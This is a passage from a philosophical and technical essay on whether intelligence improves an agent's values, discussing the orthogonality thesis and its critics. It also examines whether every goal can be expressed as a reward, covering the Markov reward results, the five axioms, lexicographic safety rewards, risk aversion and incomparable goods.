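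A goal also has to be about something, and an agent's picture of what exists can change. Someone may want to survive and think this means keeping the same atoms. If they then learn that atoms of the same kind are physically interchangeable, it is no longer clear why keeping those particular atoms should matter. They have to decide what they wanted all along, and they can't learn that from physics. An agent that wants paperclips may have a similar problem once it thinks about the world in terms of quantum fields. These effects seem to be uneven, though, since students don't usually change their taste in art after a first course in quantum mechanics.

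Taylor also points out that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 25%. An umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains and costs her 1 in bother if it doesn't, so carrying it is worth

0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25

A second walker puts the chance of rain at 50% but would gain only 4 in the rain and lose 1.5 in the dry:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25

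Two walkers both carry umbrellas, and an onlooker can't tell which expects more rain and which minds it more. Taylor rightly considers this a weaker argument, because the onlooker's ignorance doesn't show that the walkers lack separate beliefs and values.

The best reply to Taylor is that a designer could define the goal in terms of something that new theories don't change. AIXI, the theoretical agent in Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, could completely revise its theory of physics and still try to increase its reward signal. So at least some designs keep goals separate from beliefs. But this reply doesn't work for goals about the outside world, where Taylor has a good point. Many defenders of the thesis would agree with her, since they expect trouble with AI partly because it is hard to keep a goal stable while an agent learns.

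Her argument supports the claim that competence changes values, but not the claim that it improves them, and she says it doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be good. A thief who feels uneasy about robbing pensioners, for example, has inconsistent aims, which he could make consistent either by giving up theft or by getting over the unease.

### Values as a guide to what matters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry instead of swallowing it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection, stopping a harmful action before it kills the animal. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and memory work further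 in advance, letting it avoid the bush altogether. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores much of the rest, so Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

He thinks any intelligence in the real world needs a filter of this kind. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a 60-turn game has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. An agent that tried to describe all of them neutrally before judging any would never move. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the general difficulty of working out what an agent can safely ignore.

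Heylighen is right that a competent agent has to evaluate as it searches. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, the goal of winning shaped the policy and value estimates that guide its search. But its designers chose that goal, and the same method could have learned to filter options for a different one. A burglar's goals direct attention to an unlocked window as readily as a firefighter's direct it to a blocked exit. The frame problem is therefore a good argument that an intelligent agent needs values, but not that those values must be good.

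Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He says they have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, since they have no body to maintain and natural selection did not shape them to survive. They pick up human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human text, and people mostly write what their readers will accept. A model given the start of a sentence about killing innocent people will probably go on to condemn the killing. That seems true in most contexts, but the same skill lets a model continue a villain's speech in a thriller. Heylighen also wants developers to train models to refuse criminals' requests, which would hardly be necessary if knowledge always came with the right values.

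His account of evolution gives even less reason to hope that intelligence brings goodness. He says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars, coups and poisonings to the drive for dominance that it produced. If he is right, evolution, which has tied intelligence to values more closely than any other process, often tied it to bad values.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, help to explain how loosely an organism's goals are tied to reproduction. They distinguish the terminal goal of surviving long enough to reproduce, which operates across generations, from the instrumental goals that operate within a lifetime. A bacterium, for example, moves towards food and keeps its water content, temperature and acidity within limits. These terms can mislead, because an animal may drink simply to relieve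 its thirst. Relief is then a final goal for the animal, although it is only a means to the survival of its lineage. People can even work against the lineage's goal, by using contraception or entering a monastery.

Hamidi and Deacon add that organisms don't maximise the lineage's goal either. They only have to survive and reproduce well enough, which grass and grasshoppers do in different ways. Evolution therefore allows many sets of values, which fits Taylor's view that values change without converging.

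Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. An engineer writes a machine's reward, while an animal's reward may depend on how far its body is from evolved set points, such as a healthy temperature. But evolution can't begin until something already maintains and copies itself, so they trace the origin of rewards back to a simple chemical system in which one process makes catalysts, another encloses them in a container, and each keeps the other going. They think such a system can succeed or fail on its own behalf, while a reinforcement learner with an engineer's reward gets its standard of success from the engineer.

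This may matter for whether a machine is an agent in the full sense, but it doesn't seem to limit the machine's competence. AlphaGo Zero didn't set its own standard of success, yet it plays Go better than any person. Being an organism's own doesn't make a standard morally better either, since a tapeworm also acts on its own behalf.

### Selection for growing intelligence

Some critics think that selection would push machines towards one particular value. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that very strange minds could exist. But it predicts that among agents that compete with one another and improve themselves, goals that reward greater intelligence, more options and better knowledge of the world will win out over goals like making paperclips.

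The simplest reason is that making paperclips uses resources. Suppose two AI systems double their resources in every round of a competition, but one of them first uses 1% of its resources each round to make paperclips. After 100 rounds it has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what its rival has, and after 500 rounds it has less than 1%. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* therefore compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stay up for a while but something will eventually knock it over. The first essay adds a less obvious disadvantage, which is that the agent must keep working out what "paperclip" means as its understanding of physics improves, and must resist changes that would make it more adaptable.

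The obvious reply is that a clever paperclip maximiser that understood the competition would keep up with its rival and make no paperclips until it had won. The essay's author accepts that such an agent could pursue knowledge and resources "for now", but doubts that its original goal would survive so much reflection. The author says some findings would count against this prediction, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or agents with narrow, rigid targets that regularly beat agents pursuing intelligence.

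The competition might also end early. After ten rounds the paperclip maker still has 90% of its rival's resources, and with a little luck it could win and remove all its competitors. The author regards this as the crux, and replies that an agent without rivals would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. That is probably true, but an agent can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, and one with no competitors can waste some resources and still survive.

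Selection may not favour intelligence. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and that a world where simple agents can copy themselves quickly and with few resources might favour swarms of them over a few very clever ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This answer is fair for ants, but less so for software that can copy itself in seconds.

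If the argument works, it shows how competition could change the values of a population of agents, but the author says plainly that it doesn't follow that they would love humans. Selection may even work against good values, because an agent that used the 1% for famine relief would fall behind just as quickly as one that used it for paperclips.

### How a goal divides up the world

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a description of the situations an agent can be in and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's goal helps determine which situations it distinguishes. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought that people group things by the purpose they serve. On this view, different objects are all cups because a thirsty person can drink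 from them.

One example from Amir and colleagues is a walk to the park. Suppose there are six routes, and two pass a café. A walker who only wants to reach the park can treat all six as equivalent. If she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to sort them into two groups. They call each group a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Their full definition allows for chance. An experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others. A goal ranks these patterns of likelihood, and a telic state contains all the patterns that the goal ranks equally. If the walker wants the best chance of coffee, two ways of choosing a route, A and B, belong to the same telic state when

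P(coffee | A) = P(coffee | B)

If she rolls a die to choose among the six routes, her chance of passing the café is 1/3. If she tosses a coin between one café route and one other route, her chance is 1/2. She reaches the park either way, so the two methods are equivalent for the first goal but not for the second. Learning then means changing her behaviour until its pattern of likely experiences is as close as possible to a telic state she wants.

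Goals can influence competence. Someone who has walked to the park for a year without wanting coffee may have no idea which routes pass a café, and she will be slow to find one when she does want it. In chess, checkmate is too distant a goal to help much with the opening moves. Amir and colleagues suggest that a nearer goal, such as controlling the centre of the board, sorts positions more usefully. They also cite research on cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. These cells represent places the animal is trying to reach more heavily than other places.

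But the formal theory starts with the set of possible experiences and a fixed model of the environment, and only then uses a goal to group the experiences, so description doesn't depend entirely on evaluation. Similarly, a walker whose map marks every café can regroup her routes by whether they pass one when she wants a coffee. Amir and colleagues say that their framework extends standard reinforcement learning rather than contradicting it, which seems right. Their argument is most convincing for agents that can store little detail beyond what they currently need. A more capable agent may be able to keep more detail, in which case its knowledge would depend less on its goals as it became more competent.

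Amir and colleagues also describe a way for competence to affect goals. An agent could choose goals whose telic states it can reach with small changes to its behaviour. If a state is too far away, the agent could add an intermediate goal, as a chess player does. This would help an agent avoid hopeless goals, but it would help a swindler learn to cheat people step by step just as well.

### Moral judgement as valuation

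People often defend moral values by appealing to principles, which might make these values seem a special case. The philosopher Joshua May took the evidence that people consider consequences and personal harm in their moral judgements as a sign that they reason from rules. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition* (2019), the philosopher Julia Haas, who discussed reward with Sutton in 2023, argued that the same evidence fits a different explanation, in which people use the same general valuation mechanisms as for other choices. She draws on neuroeconomics, which combines the tools of neuroscience, psychology and economics (Haas 2015, *Exchanging 'Reasons' for 'Values'*).

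Haas (2017), in *Neuroeconomics and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of Barbara, who is reaching for her favourite pasta when she remembers that one of the company's executives made a homophobic remark. She likes the brand's flavour and price but prefers to support companies that treat gay people well. She then sees that a more expensive brand is on sale and buys it, without deciding what to buy in future.

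Some invented numbers show how this could work without a rule. Suppose Barbara gives her usual brand 4 for flavour, 3 for price and −3 for the remark, a total of 4. She gives the other brand 3 for flavour and 0 for its normal price. A sale adds 2, raising its total to 5, so she buys it. When the sale ends, its total falls back to 3 and she returns to her usual brand. Her moral concern affected her choice, but as one consideration among several.

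If Haas is right, people can learn moral values in much the same way as other values. Taha says that Haas and Sutton discussed changing attitudes to gender equality and the environment as signs that what societies reward had changed. They also thought that people can't simply choose what motivates them, any more than someone who likes pizza can decide to dislike it. But they suggested that intelligence might help an agent set goals with a longer-term purpose, even if those goals don't bring the most reward immediately.

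This makes it plausible that competence changes moral values, but the mechanism works the same way whatever the weights are. If Barbara had approved of the remark, it would have added 3 instead of subtracting 3, and her usual brand would have won by 10 to 5. She would have been just as competent at valuing things. Someone who learns quickly from other people's approval will learn prejudice quickly in a society that rewards it. Haas's account explains how a person could come to hold good or bad moral values, but we need some other standard to call a change in them an improvement.

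### Discovering what is worth doing

Moral realists think there is such a standard, because they hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Some of them argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover this standard, as it would discover mathematical truths, and would then act on it. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to reason well about almost everything, and they think it would be odd if this ability failed only on the question of whether paperclips were worth making. Human reason presumably evolved because it helped people to survive and have children, yet people have used it to criticise their own instincts, including disgust at harmless things.

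This is the only one of these arguments that would show that intelligence improves values. It requires that moral facts exist, that intelligence is enough to find them, and that finding them is enough to change what an agent pursues. Whether moral facts exist is an old dispute that AI does little to settle, but the other two requirements are doubtful even if moral facts do exist.

Parfit imagines a man who doesn't mind future agony if it falls on a Tuesday. This man is a problem for the idea that intelligence finds moral facts, because he knows exactly how much the pain will hurt and his preferences are consistent. If intelligence means knowing the facts and reasoning consistently, he may be very intelligent. A realist can reply that he fails to see an obvious reason to avoid pain, and that a truly intelligent being would see it. But if "intelligent" partly means seeing such reasons, then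 intelligent beings see them by definition, and it is an open question whether machines will be intelligent in this sense, however good they are at science and planning.

*Societal and technological progress* (2025) challenges the wider assumption that good reasoners will eventually agree, which it calls the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It draws a comparison with geometry, where mathematicians can choose different axioms about parallel lines and get different but consistent systems. The paper avoids assuming convergence on any question, even a factual one. That seems to go too far, because observations do force astronomers to agree about the orbits of planets. Ethics has nothing quite like these observations. People have come to agree that slavery is wrong, and moral realists can fairly cite this as progress, but the people who agree also share a human nature that a machine might lack.

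An agent may also know what is right without being moved to do it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that to have an ethics of its own, an AI must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. Lu treats these as separate capacities, and it seems a machine could have the first without the second. Some intelligent people, for example, seem to do wrong knowingly. Realists reply that such people are weak-willed or haven't fully understood the reasons against what they do, and that a perfectly rational machine would have neither fault, but training may not produce perfectly rational machines.

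The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't see education as a way to make people better. That doesn't follow, because most students already care about fairness and other people's suffering, and even on Hume's view education can show them where they fall short of those values.

Lu compares a machine that claims to have made a moral discovery with AlphaGo, whose unfamiliar moves professional players now study and copy. If an AI handled new moral cases using principles it had developed for itself, and people learned from it, Lu thinks it would be reasonable to call the morality its own. But AlphaGo's wins showed players that its moves were good. If a machine concluded that something people find repugnant was right, no score would show whether it had understood something they had missed or had made a mistake. People would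 have to judge its reasons with the moral sense they already had.

The realist argument also leaves open how intelligent an agent has to be before it discovers what is worth doing. The agent might do a lot of harm, such as stealing from many bank accounts, before it became that intelligent.

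## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

Even if a machine discovered what is worth doing, anyone who wanted to train other machines to do it would still have to turn the discovery into a reward. Each reward is a single number, and it isn't obvious that every goal can be expressed that way. Sutton thinks every goal can. His reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues date to 2004, is that we can treat any goal or purpose as the aim of maximising the expected total of the rewards an agent receives.

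This claim is about which goals a designer can give an agent, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about where abilities such as language come from. Either could be true without the other. A reward for collecting pebbles might produce every ability people have, even if no reward can express a goal such as justice. It's also possible that every goal can be expressed as a reward but that agents learn language only by imitation.

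Sutton's argument from McCarthy's definition of intelligence depends on the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues point out that if the definition and the hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to solve artificial intelligence.

### A goal that depends on the previous room

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and six colleagues imagine a designer who can convey a task to a learning agent only through rewards. The rewards must be *Markov*, meaning they depend only on the agent's latest experience. In one version, the task is a list of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the list if all the acceptable policies have the same value at the start and every other policy has a lower value.

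Some lists don't fit any Markov reward, and the simplest interesting case has only two situations and two actions. In this case, the office robot passes through the kitchen and then the lobby on each round, whatever it does. In each room it can chime or stay silent. Its owner wants it to chime exactly once per round and doesn't care where.

Let K₁ be the reward for chiming in the kitchen and K₀ the reward for staying silent there, with L₁ and L₀ for the lobby. With γ at 0.9, the four policies have these values over one round:

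| Kitchen | Lobby | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chime | Silent | K₁ + 0.9L₀ | Yes |
| Silent | Chime | K₀ + 0.9L₁ | Yes |
| Chime | Chime | K₁ + 0.9L₁ | No |
| Silent | Silent | K₀ + 0.9L₀ | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to K₁ + K₀ + 0.9(L₁ + L₀), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of rewards works. This holds for any discount factor and any number of rounds, because the robot's actions don't affect when it is in each room.

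A summary of the same research gives the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't take that into account.

Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and his colleagues generated random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the lists fitted no reward. Lists whose policies differed more from one another were more likely to fit no reward.

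The robot's owner could still get her single chime by giving up on one of the acceptable policies. She could give the robot a reward of 1 for chiming in the kitchen and 1 for staying silent in the lobby. Skalse and Abate, who are critics of the reward hypothesis, accept in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that any single policy of this simple kind is optimal under some Markov reward. But the owner can't also convey that she would be equally happy with the other policy. This matters because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so a reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly. If the robot ended up chiming only in the lobby, her reward would give it the lowest possible score, although it had done exactly what she wanted.

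The obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on more of the past. The owner could reward the robot for doing in the lobby the opposite of what it did in the kitchen, if the robot remembers what it did. Remembering one room is easy, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that an agent would rarely meet the same one twice. This is one reason why the 2021 paper covers only Markov rewards.

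### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues specify exactly which goals can be written as a reward. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if the gamble over histories that it produces always ranks higher from some point onwards. They prove that a ranking matches some Markov reward if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

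Completeness requires that for any two gambles A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. It allows ties but requires every pair to be comparable.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea breaks this axiom.

According to independence, mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better. If ≿ stands for "at least as good as" and p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then A ≿ B exactly when

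pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C

For example, an owner who prefers a can to a bottle should also prefer a coin toss between a can and a sandwich to one between a bottle and a sandwich.

Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which the gamble pA + (1−p)C is exactly as good as B. For example, an owner who prefers two cans to one and one to none must consider some gamble between two cans and none exactly as good as one can for certain.

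A ranking that obeys these four axioms has a utility function u, which gives each history a number so that the higher-ranked of two gambles always has the higher expected utility. Each time the agent has a new experience t after a history h, the designer can give it a reward equal to the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. But this reward may depend on the agent's entire history.

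The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. It requires that putting an experience t in front of two possible futures, A and B, multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every A and B. Bowling and colleagues state this without mentioning utilities. If ∼ stands for "exactly as good as", and the probability p is now 1/(1+γ(t)), the axiom is

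p(t·A) + (1−p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1−p)A

If γ(t) is 1, then p is a half and each side is a coin toss between the two futures, A and B. On the left, A comes after t, and on the right, B does. The agent must be indifferent to which future is delayed, even if one is much better than the other.

The main result follows quickly. Let A be any history h, and let B be the empty history, whose utility we can set to 0. If we take the expected utility of each side and multiply by 1 + γ(t), the axiom becomes

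u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and if we call u(t) the reward for t, this is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of an experience followed by a history is the reward for the experience plus the discounted utility of the history. In the choice between two paths, entering the corridor gives a reward of 0 and the next experience gives 5, so the utility is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The formula is slightly more general than the usual return because the discount can vary from one experience to another. An experience with a discount of 0 ends the episode, since nothing after it counts.

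The goal of chiming once breaks the fifth axiom. Silence in the lobby is better than a chime if the robot has just chimed in the kitchen, and worse if it hasn't. Under the axiom, an earlier experience can shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it. The goal obeys the other four axioms, which is why a reward with a memory can express it.

### Putting safety absolutely first

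Continuity seems harmless when the outcomes are all cans, but it is harder to accept when one of them is a death. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose the owner feels this way about the robot killing someone. She prefers ten cans to one can, and one can to a death. Continuity then requires that some gamble between ten cans and a death be exactly as good to her as one can for certain.

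No such gamble exists. She ranks the gamble as worse than one can if there is any chance of a death and better if there is none, so no probability makes the two equal.

A single reward can't reproduce this jump. Suppose each can is worth 1 and a death −1,000,000. If d is the chance of a death, the break-even point is where

10(1−d) − 1,000,000d = 1

which makes d about nine in a million. When the risk is lower than that, the robot will gamble with someone's life to get nine more cans. Raising the penalty to a billion lowers the break-even point to about nine in a billion, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

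We can still express the goal if we give up continuity. Hausner proved in 1954 that any ranking that obeys the first three axioms has utilities, as long as each outcome can have a list of numbers instead of just one. Two lists are compared by their first numbers, then by their second numbers if the first are tied, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to histories and get almost the same formula as before, with lists of numbers as rewards and a matrix in place of the discount. Two numbers are enough for the owner's goal, one for safety and one for cans.

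Probably few people want this goal, though. A robot that moves around an office always has some chance of tripping someone, so under this goal it would never collect a can if staying on its charger were even a billionth safer. The second number matters only when two options are *exactly* equally safe, which hardly ever happens outside a simplified model. People who say that safety comes first still drive to the shops, so they presumably accept very small risks for ordinary benefits. A large penalty expresses that attitude quite well, but the designer then has the unpleasant job of choosing its size.

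### Several objectives

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Skalse and Abate claimed to have disproved Sutton's hypothesis with three kinds of goal that no Markov reward can express. Their longer 2024 paper has a milder title but keeps all three.

The first kind combines several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a set of separate rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a robot looks after two plants, and its owner cares only about how much the worse-off plant grows. One routine makes the first plant grow by 10 and the second by 0, another does the reverse, and a third makes both grow by 4. The owner prefers the third. If the first plant has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the routines score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights make the third routine score highest.

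Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* correctly points out that this leaves out many reasonable ways of combining them. But a reward can combine objectives without weighting them and still be a single number. For example, the owner could reward the robot whenever the height of the shorter plant goes up. The robot would have to keep track of both plants, and the third routine would then receive 4 while the others received nothing.

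Goals that limit an average are harder to write as a reward. Suppose a robot has to deliver as many parcels as possible while using, on average, no more energy than it collects. Delivering a parcel uses one unit of energy, and a session of solar charging collects one. Delivering for certain breaks the limit, so the owner prefers a coin toss between delivering and charging, which on average delivers half a parcel and uses as much energy as it collects.

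The owner's preference reverses if each option is mixed with an equal chance of charging. Delivering for certain becomes a coin toss between delivering and charging, which is within the limit and averages half a parcel. The original coin toss becomes a one-in-four chance of delivering, which averages only a quarter of a parcel. This reversal violates independence. The numbers come from an example by Bowling and colleagues.

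A better memory doesn't help, because the rule judges a delivery partly by what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues think a goal is hard to defend if the best next action depends on pasts that never happened. That seems right for a single robot. An owner with a thousand robots might sensibly set such a limit for each one, but she probably cares about the energy the whole fleet uses, and a reward can depend on that directly.

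Some researchers prefer to use several rewards from the start. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any list of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out, even when no single reward can. To get exactly one chime per round, for example, the owner could count chimes and silences separately and require at least one of each.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals work this way. Hunger and thirst are separate drives, and their relative importance changes with the animal's condition. This isn't strong evidence against a single reward, because a single reward can also depend on the animal's condition, giving water more value when the animal is thirsty.

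The practical argument for scoring each objective separately is better, and it would hold even if the reward hypothesis were true. Designers will often get the balance between objectives wrong the first time, and people's priorities change. A self-driving car with separate scores for travel time, energy use and harm can learn several policies in advance and switch between them when its overseers change the balance. It can also report which trade-off led to a bad decision, whereas a car with one score can report only that it predicted a high score.

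### Avoiding risk

Skalse and Abate's second kind of goal involves caution. Suppose one route always yields 5 cans, and another yields 11 half the time and none otherwise. The second averages 5.5, so a robot that maximises the expected number of cans will take it. An owner who prefers the reliable 5 could try giving each extra can less value, as economists do with money. If she values a total of n cans at √n, the reliable route is worth √5 (about 2.24) and the risky one is worth half of √11 (about 1.66).

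They prove that no Markov reward can do this in general, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or higher. A new reward that ranks every sequence of events in the same order as the old one can only multiply the old returns by a positive constant or add a constant to them, so it can't apply a nonlinear function such as a square root.

Whether the robot should be cautious depends on how many cans it already has. If it starts with 100, the reliable route gives √105, or about 10.247, while the gamble averages (√100 + √111)/2, or about 10.268, so it should now take the gamble. A reward that depends only on the latest step is the same whether the robot started with 100 cans or none, so it can't capture this difference.

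The problem goes away if the robot keeps a running total, because the owner can then set each reward to the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that scalar rewards can represent risk aversion, as long as the reward can depend on the running total.

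Another kind of caution violates independence, so keeping a total isn't enough. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), whose dogmas Hamidi and Deacon examined, counts the reward hypothesis as the third dogma and cites a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a standard version, people choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, and many choose the chance at five million.

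Within each pair, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the choice. Without the shared part, both pairs offer the same choice, so someone who takes the million in one should take it in the other. No utilities for sums of money fit both popular answers.

Bowling and colleagues reply to this evidence that people often act in ways that don't serve their goals, so irrational choices don't show that the goals themselves are irrational. Another reply is that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is a worse outcome than just winning nothing. Bowling and colleagues' histories include the agent's actions, so a reward could account for the regret. It is reasonable to count some differences of this kind, but if any difference in what someone turned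 down can count as a difference in outcome, almost no pattern of choices will violate independence, and the hypothesis will rule out very little.

Many reinforcement learners violate independence by design. They choose actions at random, favouring better ones, and their training adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. If the agent has two actions, each worth 1, a common version of the formula gives its situation a value of 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. Under independence, the value would be 1, because any mixture of two things worth 1 is also worth 1.

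Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, defends the bonus by applying independence only to chance events, such as a slippery floor, and giving the agent's own choices separate axioms, which lead to exactly this bonus. He argues that an agent that picks at random could still have acted otherwise, unlike an agent facing a lottery run by someone else. Designers then have to decide whether an agent should value its own ability to choose. Listing one of the actions a second time raises the value to 1 + log 3, about 2.10, even though the agent can do nothing new. Pitis accepts that his axioms are unsuitable when actions duplicate each other.

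### What an agent could have done

The third kind of goal that Skalse and Abate describe concerns what is possible for an agent. For example, an owner may tell a robot to always be *able* to return to its starting point. She isn't asking it to return, so she can't simply reward it for coming back.

In a building she knows, she can list the rooms with no way out and penalise the robot for entering them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses an instruction like this in every environment. The robot might do and observe exactly the same things in two buildings, even if a door had silently locked behind it in only one of them, so even a complete record of its experience wouldn't reveal the difference.

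Bowling and colleagues allow a designer to observe more than the agent does, so an owner who knows about the lock could still supply the right reward. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, while reinforcement learning is attractive because agents can learn in places nobody has mapped. Both points seem correct. A reward can express the instruction, but only after someone has worked out what the robot can and can't do.

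This matters for safety because a training simulator may be inaccurate. A robot that learns to avoid only the places where accidents happen in the simulator may go somewhere dangerous in reality. It would be safer if it also avoided places where an accident *could* easily happen.

In a related example from the 2021 paper, two policies differ only in what they do in a situation that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts only one of them. Both policies have the same value at the start, whatever the reward. This isn't a counterexample for Bowling and colleagues, because their definition treats policies that produce the same histories as equally good.

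That is sensible when the goal is to collect cans, but less so when people care about an agent's character. An employer may want a security guard who would refuse a bribe, not just one who has never been offered one. If nobody offers either guard a bribe, a reward based on what they do will give them the same score.

### Goods that are hard to compare

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also question completeness. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared, and add the everyday example of comparing a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

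Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If someone found two careers equally good, a slightly higher salary in one should decide the choice, but many people would remain undecided. A complete ranking cannot represent this indecision. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that drops the completeness axiom for similar reasons.

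An agent still has to act, however. If a reward function assigns numbers to both justice and mercy, it implies a rate of exchange between them, even if its designer doesn't believe there is one. Abel and colleagues say that the hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and they don't conclude that researchers should abandon reward. They ask researchers to learn what the axioms rule out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

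### Reward as a notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, two of the same researchers, Abel and Ho (2026), take a different approach and treat reward as a notation for goals. They borrow the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning from linguistics. They think two rewards with different numbers can mean the same thing, just as two differently worded sentences can.

On this view, the meaning of a set of rewards is the order of preference it gives over policies. Rewards add up to values, and values rank the policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. For example, the two-path agent chooses between a reward of 1 on the left and a reward of 0 followed by 5 on the right. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, so the meaning stays the same. But if the designer subtracts 10 from every reward, the agent prefers the shorter left-hand path, and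 the meaning changes.

Abel and Ho give a less obvious case from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who studied how to add encouragement along the way without changing which policy is best. Suppose the designer wants to encourage the two-path agent to enter the corridor. The designer can give it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on entering, as long as it loses 3 on leaving. The right-hand path is then worth

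2.7 + 0.9 × (5 − 3) = 4.5

as before. Without the deduction it would be worth 7.2, and the agent would choose it even over a left-hand reward of 6, which is really the better option. Abel and Ho compare this to a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also dislikes getting slower, her best plan is to keep slowing down so that she can improve again.

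On this account, asking whether a goal can be written as a reward means asking whether a particular notation can express a particular order of preference. Markov reward cannot express "chime exactly once", but reward with a memory can, and so can a pair of rewards with a minimum for each. Abel and Ho list other notations, such as formulas in temporal logic, that can express more than Markov reward can. But Markov rewards are easy to calculate with, because an agent can work out the value of a situation from the values one step later, and a richer notation may lose this advantage. For example, Abel and Ho note that an agent's average reward over an unlimited future is harder to compute than a discounted return.

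Taken literally, the reward hypothesis is false if rewards must be Markov. It is much more plausible if a reward can depend on the whole history. The goal must still obey the first four axioms, though, and some people will reasonably reject completeness or continuity.

The axioms only require that preferences fit together, whether the goal is good or bad. If an order of preference obeys all five, so does the reverse order, which the designer can express by keeping the discounts and changing the sign of every reward. Any Markov reward for saving lives therefore has a counterpart for ending them. Goals that fail the axioms are no better or worse as a group, since a robot that put killing absolutely first would break continuity, as would one that put safety absolutely first.

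## Whether intelligence can be measured without assuming what the agent wants

Reversing the sign of every reward also creates a problem for measuring intelligence by the reward an agent collects. An agent that wants the opposite of what the examiner rewards will get a terrible score however intelligent it is, just as a pupil who knows all the answers will fail a test if they deliberately get every one wrong.

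### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and machines. They looked at experts' definitions of human intelligence and took their common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to McCarthy's definition.

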